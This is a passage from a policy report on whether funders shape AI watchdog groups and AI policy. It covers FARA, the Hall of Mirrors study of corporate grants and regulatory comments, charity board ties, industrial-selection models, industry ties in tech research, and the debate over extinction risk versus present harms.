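Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls in which voters were evenly split on having a data centre near them in August 2025, but 71% opposed one by the following May. He accepts that fringe groups linked to Singham's network may have helped block projects in one or two places. Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op* counts 21 campaigns in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small party that shares leaders with some of these groups. Even if that count is right, local campaigns by a small party can't easily explain such a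 large national shift in less than a year. Some people who want more data centres agree, including Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who called it a path to failure to pretend that "AI anxiety is fake".

### What the Foreign Agents Registration Act covers

Cotton and other Republicans want the Justice Department to examine these groups under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Congress passed the law in 1938 to expose foreign propaganda. It requires people who act in the United States for a "foreign principal" to register and disclose the relationship. Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* explains that a foreign principal can be a government, political party, company, nonprofit or private individual, so the law can apply to people acting for a foreign billionaire as well as for a foreign government.

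A group that takes foreign money is a foreign agent only if it acts at the order, request, direction or control of a foreign principal, or of an intermediary that a foreign principal largely controls or funds. It must also do certain kinds of work, such as trying to influence American officials or the public on policy. In one case, a court found that shared staff, shared facilities and similar views did not prove such a relationship. Some of Lyman's evidence that Singham's groups work together is of this kind. He notes that they share staff and offices and republish one another's articles.

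FARA could apply to those groups even if all the money is Singham's own. The law treats an American citizen abroad as a foreign principal unless that person is still domiciled in the United States. So prosecutors might not need to trace the money to Beijing, but they would have to show that the groups act at Singham's request or direction.

The law also has broad exemptions. ICNL (2026), a legal guide for nonprofits, lists one for activities that do not mainly serve a foreign interest and another for purely academic, scientific or religious work. Whoever claims an exemption must prove it applies. Many think tanks rely on the academic exemption, but it does not cover agents who engage in political activities, according to Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022). A think tank acting for a foreign government could study chip exports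 under the exemption, but might have to register if it pressed Congress to change the export rules.

The Justice Department concluded in one opinion that an American foundation was a foreign agent because it handed out money in the United States under a foreign government's grant agreement. The department did not require the foundation to register as long as its work stayed academic.

FARA therefore covers something close to an influence effect and largely leaves out selection effects. A Swiss donor who funds groups that already oppose data centres, and asks nothing of them, does not make them foreign agents. The proposed FRONT Act would change this by requiring some tax-exempt groups to register if they received funds from a "foreign country of concern", according to Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*.

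Enforcement of FARA has varied. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the law to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. When Lyman's report came out in May 2026, prosecutors had not charged any group in Singham's network under FARA. In September 2026, the Justice Department warned the public that unregistered agents could face civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026).

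### Pressure without grants

Governments can also pressure watchdogs that take no money from them. Two days before the Justice Department's warning, Trump posted that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. In *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, Klippenstein (2026) treats the warning as a threat to critics of AI, though it names no specific protests.

Smith has asked the Treasury to revoke the tax-exempt status of the groups he accuses. Nina Olson, who runs the Center for Taxpayer Rights, told NOTUS that to do that, the IRS would probably have to declare a group a terrorist organisation or accuse it of getting support from one. Even a group that won in court could face heavy legal bills. A small watchdog might decide it is safer to turn down foreign donors or avoid the subject of data centres.

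Access Now has had a similar problem with China. It held RightsCon, its digital rights conference, in Taiwan in 2025 and planned another in Zambia. The Zambian event never took place, and Access Now partly blamed Chinese pressure to exclude Taiwanese participants, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog. Access Now lists no Chinese government grants since the start of 2023, so China had no funding to withdraw.

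## The view that money follows conviction, and whether grants change what groups say

When critics accuse a watchdog of serving its donors, its staff usually reply that they held their views first and the donors then looked for people who shared them. If that is right, a grant lets a group say more of what it was already saying. A list of its donors shows what the donors believe but doesn't explain why the group believes it.

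### Why belief might come first

Several cases fit the view that money follows conviction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was working on the dangers of advanced AI ten years before Open Philanthropy began making AI grants, and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser feared superintelligence before he had grants to make. Access Now held the same views when it left the Partnership on AI as when it joined.

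Donors also have a practical reason to look for people who already agree with them, since that is easier than converting opponents. A group that changed its position for money might change it back, its staff might resign in protest, and a leaked email could discredit all its published work.

The view's defenders add that a claim's truth doesn't depend on who paid for it. If a test shows that a chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen, they argue, a sceptic should look for flaws in the test rather than at who funded it. Scientists who work for companies have long said the same. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, quote three who call distrust of company researchers "completely irrational", since those researchers trained at the same universities, under the same mentors, as everyone else.

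That argument works best for readers who can check the claim themselves. A congressional aide with only an afternoon can't rerun a safety test, so the aide relies on who is making the claim and how many others agree. Funding can affect who speaks and how many agree without making any claim false.

If money only follows conviction, what a group says should not change when a grant arrives or runs out. AI watchdogs are too few and too new to test this easily, but economists have tested it on a much larger group of American nonprofits that take money from companies.

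### Grants and comments to regulators

Before a US federal agency finishes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them. It then publishes the final rule with a discussion of the comments. Regulators expect companies to argue for their own interests, so a nonprofit that agrees with a company can be more persuasive than the company, provided the regulator thinks the two are independent.

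*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether grants change what groups say. The five economists collected the nearly one million comments that organisations filed on a federal website from 2003 to 2016, and the tax returns of charitable foundations tied to large American companies. The returns list every grant above $5,000 but not the recipient's tax number, so the economists matched grants to nonprofits by name, city and state. Their main sample had 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received at least one of these grants and filed at least one comment.

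A simple comparison would show that nonprofits often comment on the same rules as their donors, but this would be little evidence that donations change what nonprofits say. A drug company tends to give to health charities, and both care about rules on medicines with or without the donation.

To deal with this problem, the economists used firm-grantee fixed effects, which means they compared each pair of company and nonprofit only with itself in other years. Suppose a drug company and a patients' group comment on the same rule in five years out of ten. The economists would treat that 50% rate as the pair's normal level and check whether the five years tend to come just after grants. If they do, shared interests that stay the same over the decade can't explain the timing, because those interests were also there in the other five years.

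In an average year, a given company and nonprofit had only a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. A grant in the same year or the year before was associated with an increase of 1.17 percentage points without the fixed effects and 0.13 points with them. The smaller increase equals 76% of the average rate, which is the study's best-known result.

The drop from 1.17 to 0.13 has had less attention, and it favours the conviction view. Almost nine-tenths of the original link disappeared once the economists allowed for lasting features of each pair, such as working in the same field or sharing an outlook. But some of what disappeared could be influence, because the method only detects changes over time. It would miss the influence of a company that gave to the same group every year and shaped everything it wrote.

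The link also held after controlling for years in which a company or a nonprofit was unusually active overall, with a recent grant associated with a 46% increase. Grants made in the year after a comment had no such link, so companies don't seem to have been rewarding nonprofits for comments already filed.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review, a magazine about nonprofits, highlighted a more dramatic finding from the same study, that a nonprofit was 3 to 5.5 times more likely to comment on a rule when one of its donors had done so. But that figure counts grants from any year and doesn't compare the same donor and nonprofit at different times, so it is weaker evidence that money changed anything.

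### What the comments said

The economists then used software to compare the wording of the comments. It scores two texts as more alike when they share words, with extra weight for rare ones. After a recent grant, a nonprofit's comment was more similar to its donor's than was usual for that pair, by 6.1% of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a middling pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. The result is also statistically weak, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 5% to 10% of the time if grants had no effect.

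Similar words can express opposite opinions, so the economists also used a list of negative words to measure how negative each comment was. Grants had no clear relationship with whether the donor and the nonprofit were equally negative. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that nonprofits weren't using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them. The study also found no shift towards the donor's tone, although a word list is a crude way to measure what someone thinks of a regulation.

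The effect was clearer in the regulators' own writing. When a company's recent grantee had also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer in wording to the company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation, than to comments from companies without a recent grantee commenting on that rule. At agencies that routinely name commenters, the discussion also mentioned the company about a third more often. Accounting for the company's spending on lobbyists did not change the economists' result on wording.

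The researchers couldn't do the same with the legal text of the rules because its style is too different from that of a comment. So a company with a friendly nonprofit on its side seems to get more of the regulator's attention, but the study doesn't show that it gets a better rule.

Bertrand and colleagues estimate that companies gave $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as the companies did, almost half of what the companies spent lobbying the same agencies. The estimate excludes money that companies gave directly instead of through a foundation, because the economists could not trace it.

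### For sale, or just better funded

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for these patterns. Under "comments-for-sale," nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money, which would be an influence effect. Under "comments facilitation," a company finds a nonprofit that already agrees with it about a coming rule and gives it enough money to say so. That is mostly a selection effect, although the grant may determine whether the nonprofit comments at all.

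One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a grant changed what a group said. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to help poor and minority families get mortgages. The next year, both commented on a rule that would have made lenders keep a share of the risk on many home loans. Both wanted wider exemptions and warned about the burden of large down payments. The bank had an obvious interest in looser rules, but a group that wants poor families to own homes has its own reason to oppose a 20% down payment, and it might have written the same comment without the grant. The economists say they aren't accusing either organisation of deception.

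The timing evidence rules out the simplest version of the conviction view, in which a company and a nonprofit agree in general and the grants don't affect when they speak up. But a company might still give only when the two agree on the rule being written. The economists tested for this by comparing comments within the same agency, industry and type of nonprofit. The wording was still closer after a grant, but by only 3.2% of a standard deviation, and the result was again weak.

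They suggest that the view that money follows conviction could explain everything only if companies aimed their grants very precisely. That may not be so hard, since, as they note elsewhere, large companies keep staff in Washington who follow the agencies daily and line up allies before a rule comes out. Those staff could probably tell a company's foundation which nonprofits would soon be useful.

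Better evidence would come from groups that had taken a position before the money arrived. Save the Children had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several parts of the United States. In 2009 it got more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, and in 2010 it dropped the campaign. An association of children's dentists used to call soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million, it began describing the evidence as "unclear". Some local chapters of the NAACP likewise backed electric utilities that gave them money.

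These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that money only follows conviction. But they were found by journalists, campaigners and lawyers who were looking for scandals, so they don't show how often such reversals happen. Even in these cases, something other than the gift could have caused the change.

Grants can mislead regulators even if they change nobody's mind. Suppose ten nonprofits privately agree with a company and ten disagree, but none can afford to comment. If the company pays for its ten allies to write in, the regulator sees ten apparently independent groups on one side and none on the other. Every comment is sincere, but together they give the regulator a false picture of how nonprofits are divided. Telling the regulator about the grants would help. Companies seem to understand this. In a leaked email about groups that would defend its weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive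 wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

### Company directors on charity boards

Companies can also be tied to a nonprofit through its board. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Ahn, Houston and Kim, 2025) used tax, board and lobbying records from 1999 to 2017 to study American charities whose boards included a director of a company. Charities with these ties spent 12% to 14% more on lobbying about issues that the connected companies also lobbied on, according to a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*New Study Reveals Corporate Directors on Charity Boards Drive Pro-Corporate Lobbying*, 2025).

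Board ties mattered more than donations in this study. The link remained when the researchers left out companies that also gave money. The charities' lobbying shifted towards a company's interests when one of its directors joined the board, and away when the director left.

The departures are stronger evidence of influence than the arrivals. A university might recruit a banker to its board because it already plans to work on banking policy. It is harder to explain why the university would lose interest in the subject when the banker retires, unless the banker was part of the reason for that interest.

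A 2020 draft by Ahn and colleagues gives a suggestive example. Earl Graves Sr. was a trustee of the American Museum of Natural History and a director of American Airlines' parent company. In 2004 the museum was one of the top five lobbying clients on aerospace, alongside Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Graves left the company's board at the beginning of 2008, and the museum stopped lobbying on aerospace. Ahn and colleagues say he remained a trustee, so his own views and his place at the museum can't easily explain the change. But the museum runs a planetarium, so it may have had its own reasons to care about space.

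A charity can lobby on the same issue as a company without taking its side. In an appendix, Ahn and colleagues compare educational charities that had ties to defence companies with those that had none. The connected charities were much more likely to lobby on defence (18.5% against 7.4%). They were also more likely to take the companies' side on particular bills (2.3% against 1.1%), but that gap could easily be chance. The difference in positions was clearer for ties to financial companies (3.7% against 0.6%). None of these comparisons account for other differences between the charities.

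Money may still matter indirectly. In the draft, the link was stronger for charities that were smaller and more dependent on grants and donations, and charities that lobbied for a connected company's interests received more of both. A director who doesn't donate can still introduce a charity to people who do. The hope of those introductions may change what the charity lobbies for more than anything a director says in a meeting.

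### How a field can shift when nobody changes their mind

Donors could change what a field as a whole seems to believe even if their grants changed no one's views. Holman and Bruner call this "industrial selection" and illustrate it with a medical disaster.

In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors gave drugs for irregular heartbeats to many patients, hoping to prevent heart attacks. Researchers disagreed about how to test the drugs. A cautious group at Harvard wanted to see whether patients lived longer, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, checked whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded Morganroth and others who used the quick method. With that money, these researchers published more, organised conferences and advised regulators, and the quick method became standard.

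A large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had used much the same methods before he worked with the companies as after, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. One researcher, Robert Winkle, did change his mind after noticing potentially deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

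Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check that this could happen among researchers whom money can't sway. Twenty simulated researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and giving nothing, which succeeds 50% of the time. In each round, every researcher tests whichever option looks better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues.

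The researchers measure success in different ways, so some honestly find the drug more effective than it is. They also run different numbers of trials, from 50 to 100 a round. Now and then one leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who copies the methods of someone already in the field. Each researcher's chance of being copied is proportional to the number of trials they run.

The company's only action is to pay for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, it funds any researcher who sees the drug succeed more than 48% of the time. The money has no direct effect on what the researcher believes.

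With each grant, the favoured researcher produces more of the evidence that colleagues learn from and trains more of the next generation. If all the researchers run 75 trials a round and the company pays one of them to run another 100, that researcher's chance of training the next newcomer rises from about 5% to about 11%.

In the simulations, company money made the researchers less likely to settle on the right answer, and bigger grants made this worse. The money did no harm when everyone used the same methods, because the company had no reason to fund one researcher over another. Disagreement about methods is usually healthy in science, but here it let the company influence the result.

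Adding an independent funder can make the bias worse. In the model, a public agency rewards merit by funding anyone who runs more than 75 trials. A researcher who runs 60 trials alone and 20 more with company money qualifies, while a colleague who runs 70 without help does not. The agency is unbiased, but its funding adds to the company's bias. When the agency ignores company-funded trials in judging productivity, its money helps the field reach the right answer.

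Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no real company knows in advance which researchers' methods will favor its product. They built a model in which the company has to learn this from results, and the bias still appeared. Giving some grants at random reduced the bias. They also doubt that a real agency could reliably tell which work a company had paid for, since researchers often disclose their funding poorly.

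*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that the effect can be even stronger if companies also publicise the results they like. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) extends the idea to technology companies. All the models show that selection can bias a field, but they don't measure how often it does.

Suppose there are 100 watchdog groups with one employee each, and 20 of the groups hold view A. A donor who likes view A pays each of those 20 to hire ten more people who already share it. The 20 groups now employ 220 people, and the other 80 groups still employ 80. The share of staff who hold view A has risen from 20% to 73%, though nobody has changed their mind and 80 of the 100 groups still reject it.

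An independent funder now offers money for 100 more jobs. If we again assume that each group hires people who share its views, the result depends on how the funder chooses among the groups.

| | Staff who hold view A | Other staff | View A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After the donor's grants | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| Independent funder pays only groups with more than five staff | 320 | 80 | 80% |
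| Independent funder pays for one job at every group | 240 | 160 | 60% |

Here, backing groups with a "proven track record" would favour the groups the donor had already made big, even though the criterion sounds neutral. Treating every group equally helps, but view A still has three times its original share.

None of this refutes the conviction view. In the heart-drug model, the company picks researchers whose methods hide the truth, because that is profitable. A donor who picked groups for careful methods would push a field towards the truth by the same process, and the conviction view's defenders can reasonably say that their donors do this. But a donor who picks groups for their conclusions will usually believe those conclusions are correct, so sincerity isn't enough to tell the two kinds of donor apart.

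### What carries over to AI groups

The studies of comments and charity boards concern companies. They offer little direct evidence about private foundations such as Ford and Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving's main backer), which have no product of their own for a regulation to protect. The 76% figure should not be applied to a foundation's grant to METR or the AI Now Institute. Both studies also use data that ends before most of today's safety-focused groups existed.

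These findings are more relevant to watchdogs that take company money, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, or that have company directors on their boards, such as the Partnership on AI. Even for these groups, the evidence is mixed. Bertrand and colleagues found stronger links between grants and comments in industries that a few companies dominate, and on rules that drew many comments from nonprofits. AI regulation often fits both descriptions. But donations seemed less likely to prompt comments from nonprofits that focus on research or policy, as most AI watchdogs do, than from other nonprofits, though this result was weak.

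The comments study looks for changes soon after a company gives. This method would struggle to detect any effect of general support that lasts for years, such as the Packard Foundation's grant to the Center for Democracy and Technology, on what a group said, because there is no clear before and after to compare.

Selection carries over more easily to AI policy, where people disagree, a funder picks among them, and money brings more influence. Those conditions are enough, without a donor who wants to make a profit or a recipient who can be bought. Coefficient Giving has helped create organisations as well as expand them, so its choices affect which views have any institution behind them. If every group it funds is sincere, the charge that it buys opinions fails, but critics can still argue that the field would look different if someone else had chosen the groups.

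Researchers could test whether grants influence AI groups much as the economists tested other nonprofits, by comparing what each group published before and after its grants. They would need to know when the money arrived, so Epoch AI, which publishes the dates of its larger gifts, would be a good place to start. They would also need each group's earlier positions on the same questions, which may not exist for an organisation that its main donor helped to create.

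## Whether funders decide which AI questions get asked

A funder can shape a debate without changing anyone's conclusions, by paying for research on some questions and not others. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in university research funded by tech companies. They have found that company ties are common and, in one field, are associated with particular topics. There is much less evidence about research at nonprofits, or about funding from foundations and rich donors.

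### Company money in computer science

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) used web pages and CVs to check whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 tech companies. They then also counted professors whose graduate training a company had helped pay for, and those who had ever worked for one, even as an intern.

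| Professors | Had a company grant or award | Had any company tie |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| The 135 who worked on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| The 49 with a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out professors who gave too little information online to classify. This affects the 97% most, because it excludes 16 of the 49 professors who had written on ethics. The true share could be anywhere from 65%, if none of the 16 had a tie, to 98%, if all of them did. The 97% is probably too high, because one internship on a CV was enough to count as a tie, while ruling out ties required a fairly full record.

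The table also gives little reason to think companies singled out ethics researchers for funding. Professors who had written on ethics were no more likely to have received a company grant than AI professors in general.

Companies may have had more say over the events where researchers discuss what to study. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, from 2015 to 2019. All but one had an organiser with recent ties to a big tech company, and the exception featured four heads of AI from big banks. Abdalla and Abdalla also describe how a privacy workshop organised by Google researchers concentrated on keeping data safe from attackers and paid less attention to privacy as a human right.

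Abdalla and Abdalla write that they cannot prove tech companies meant to influence universities. Lawsuits had revealed the tobacco companies' aims by exposing their internal papers, but no lawsuit had done this for tech. They argue that money influences research whatever the funder intends, because professors who need grants will propose work that a company might like. This is plausible, but their count of who received money can't test it, because it doesn't show what anyone studied before and after. They also caution that the four elite universities they examined may not be typical.

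### Which social media questions get studied

A newer study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the question because it compares company ties with research topics. The team examined 295 papers about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for any author who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or written a paper with their staff in the previous three to five years, depending on how far back each journal asks authors to declare competing interests.

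About half the papers (49%) had at least one such author, but a reader could have learned of a tie from only 20% of them. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. The definition of a tie is broad and includes having written a paper with a company employee, which was the most common kind. It also includes funding from a company the paper wasn't about, such as Google funding for an author of a paper about Twitter.

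The researchers probably missed many ties. When they checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors, they found that public records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any company ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support and collaboration. But authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties. People with ties also helped decide what the journals published, since editors with company ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only a fifth of the papers had no author, editor or reviewer with company ties. That estimate is less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who let the journals name them.

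To compare topics, the researchers sorted the papers into five groups by the sources they cited. In three of the groups (mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis), company ties were about as common as in the whole collection. They were more common in research on why people share misinformation and less common in research on how platforms behave.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, an earlier paper from the same team, explains why a company might prefer research on users to research on its platform. Harm on social media usually results from both the platform's design and its users' behaviour. A study of users tends to suggest labels or warnings that discourage people from sharing false stories, and Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted such research. A study of the platform might suggest changing how it ranks posts, which could cost the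 company more. Even honest, useful research on users can draw attention away from the design.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't say how the pattern arose. Companies may have backed people who already studied users (a selection effect), or researchers may have moved to that subject to get money or data (an influence effect). There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platforms. The cause could be uneven funding, or it could be that showing volunteers false headlines is easier than studying a ranking system without the company's help.

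A better example of a question that someone may have deliberately avoided comes from Meta. Four employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They also said its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect data on children using its virtual reality headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. Meta has said that if it deleted any data, it did so to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right, outside researchers could not easily have filled the gap, because Meta controls the headsets and the data. Groups that test AI models similarly depend on companies for access.

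Researchers neglect some AI questions for reasons unrelated to money. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that developers can easily spot openly hostile remarks about an ethnic group and train a chatbot not to make them, but that subtler prejudice in the words a chatbot associates with different people is harder to find and often survives the training. A field that studied only what it could measure well would overlook such problems no matter who funded it.

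### Who sets the agenda in AI policy

Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues in early 2024 gave examples of how companies set the agenda. An AI ethics researcher said that a focus on the text and images AI produces meant that its uses in policing, surveillance and war were ignored. Others said that companies' voluntary safety commitments became the starting point for regulation.

"Academic capture", meaning company influence over researchers, came up in 10 of the 17 interviews. A former congressional staffer described a selection effect, in which companies support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their view. The staffer was talking about academics, but people in three interviews thought think tanks could be open to the same kinds of influence.

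Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their answers are informed opinions rather than measurements. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random, and it included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

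Wei and colleagues chose to study only companies, so their interviews can't show whether foundations set the agenda too. RAND paid for the work with gifts from supporters, whom the paper doesn't name. RAND had received money from Open Philanthropy the year before, but that doesn't mean Open Philanthropy paid for these interviews or affected their scope.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. They found 249 examples. Among the most common were attempts to control the story, especially the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Companies were lobbying hard at those times, so the count is weak evidence about ordinary months. A company can also repeat that claim without funding anyone,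 and some people who make it believe it.

Demanding more evidence before regulating also affects the agenda, because it moves the discussion from what to do about a risk to whether the risk exists. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, on these grounds. They found that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta and others had co-founded AI companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without specifying which ones.

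Companies could also overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 comments that companies, nonprofits, universities and others sent to US agencies. The comments came from 40 dockets, the files where agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

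Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Civil society groups cited research articles more than three times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is "little support" for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in their comments alone. They add that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

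Thirty-eight organisations, 5% of the total, produced 55% of the citations that organisations made to their own work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses, so civil society groups, like companies, try to put their own research in front of regulators.

The number of sources in a comment is a rough measure of how much it helps a regulator, because a nonprofit could cite 30 papers that all support its own side. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of sources, but they did not examine what the citations were for. They also could not measure whether the comments affected any rule, because many of the dockets have not yet led to one.

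The study's main limitation on the question of funding is that it sorts commenters by type and not by funder. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which gets about a quarter of its income from companies, would count as civil society alongside a group that refuses company money. *Hall of Mirrors* found that nonprofits were more likely to comment on the same rules as a company soon after the company gave them a grant. If that happens with AI, some seemingly independent evidence from civil society may have come from company-backed groups. Sorting by type also makes it impossible to tell whether groups funded by Coefficient Giving warn regulators about different dangers from groups funded by Ford.

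### Whether extinction risk crowds out present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial made the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on assessing extreme risks, quotes the editorial and disputes it.

The best test of the complaint so far concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

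The items about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause those present harms than to threaten humanity.

The second experiment did produce one contrary result, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests the researchers ran, this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In the third experiment, which was larger, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke, though a small effect remains possible.

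In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, saying the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments don't rule out every kind of distraction. They measured how people felt after reading a few headlines, not after years of coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could worry about all of them at once, whereas a legislator with limited time or a foundation with limited money has to choose among them.

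Critics usually have those choices in mind, but the evidence about them is scattered. Rights-focused groups do not seem to have lost money when extinction became a major topic in the spring of 2023. In 2021, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The Humanity AI pledge followed two years later. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on the 2023 grant before extinction became a major topic, but it is harder to explain the pledge by such a delay.

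Most of the money for safety work also comes from donors who were unlikely to give it to rights-focused groups. If Coefficient Giving had spent less on AI, it would most likely have given more to its other causes, such as malaria prevention. Those causes don't appear to have lost funding, since its published figures imply that its giving outside AI rose from about $500 million in 2024 to at least $650 million in 2025.

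However, a group's budget can grow while its share of the field shrinks. Coefficient planned to spend roughly ten times as much on AI in 2026 as Humanity AI was likely to. The larger budget pays for far more reports, staff and meetings with officials. A Senate office with a Horizon fellow may spend less time on welfare algorithms even if the groups studying them are better funded than before. Critics who say the agenda has shifted therefore have a better case than those who say the money has disappeared.

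Government action since 2023 gives some support to both sides. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. A few days later, Britain's AI Safety Summit held four round tables on risk, three about dangers related to extinction and one about threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Neither the order nor the summit shows what governments would have discussed if the donors had spent their money differently.

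Safety campaigners may have their own reasons to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, concern rose more in response to nearer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. If safety-focused groups act on these findings, they will pay more attention to present harms, but they may also start competing with rights-focused groups over how to define those harms.

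### The missing study

No published study has matched the grants AI watchdogs receive with the topics they later work on and the positions they take. Some of the data already exists. Tran and colleagues have identified who commented on 40 dockets, and foundations' tax returns list whom they paid and how much. Matching these records would show whether groups with the same funder raise the same dangers, although groups that already cared about those dangers might have sought out the same funder.

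A stronger study would include the applicants a funder turned down. If a foundation scored its applicants, researchers could compare the ten that narrowly won a grant with the ten that narrowly missed one. The two sets should have been similar at the start, and the applications would record what each applicant planned to study. Two years later, people who did not know which applicants had won could sort everything the 20 had published by topic and by position on particular bills.

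If the winners had moved towards the foundation's favourite subjects while the losers kept to their plans, the grants would have changed what groups study. If no group had changed subject but the losers had shrunk or closed, the foundation would have set the agenda just by choosing which groups to fund. If the winners had changed their positions on bills, that would support the more serious charge that the grants had bought opinions.

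Funders would have to volunteer their scores and rejected applications on a large scale. Bertrand and colleagues needed thousands of nonprofits to detect a small effect of company grants, and a comparison of 20 watchdogs could reveal only a very large effect.

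## Whether watchdogs spare the companies whose shares pay for them

Several of the largest donors to AI safety groups were early investors in AI companies, especially Anthropic. Critics say this makes it hard for safety-focused groups to judge Anthropic fairly, because a harsh assessment could reduce the wealth that pays their salaries. Foundation for Freedom Online complains that investors in the AI companies also support the institutions that assess them. This conflict can exist even if Anthropic gives a watchdog nothing, so the charge differs from the claim that companies pay for mild criticism.

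### How a share price becomes a grant

The link begins when a donor who worries about AI invests in a company that promises to be careful. The company grows, partly by building the kind of system the donor worries about, and the donor's shares rise in value. The donor can then give more to nonprofits, some of which assess the company. Staff at those nonprofits can notice, without being told, that their budget tends to rise with the company's share price.

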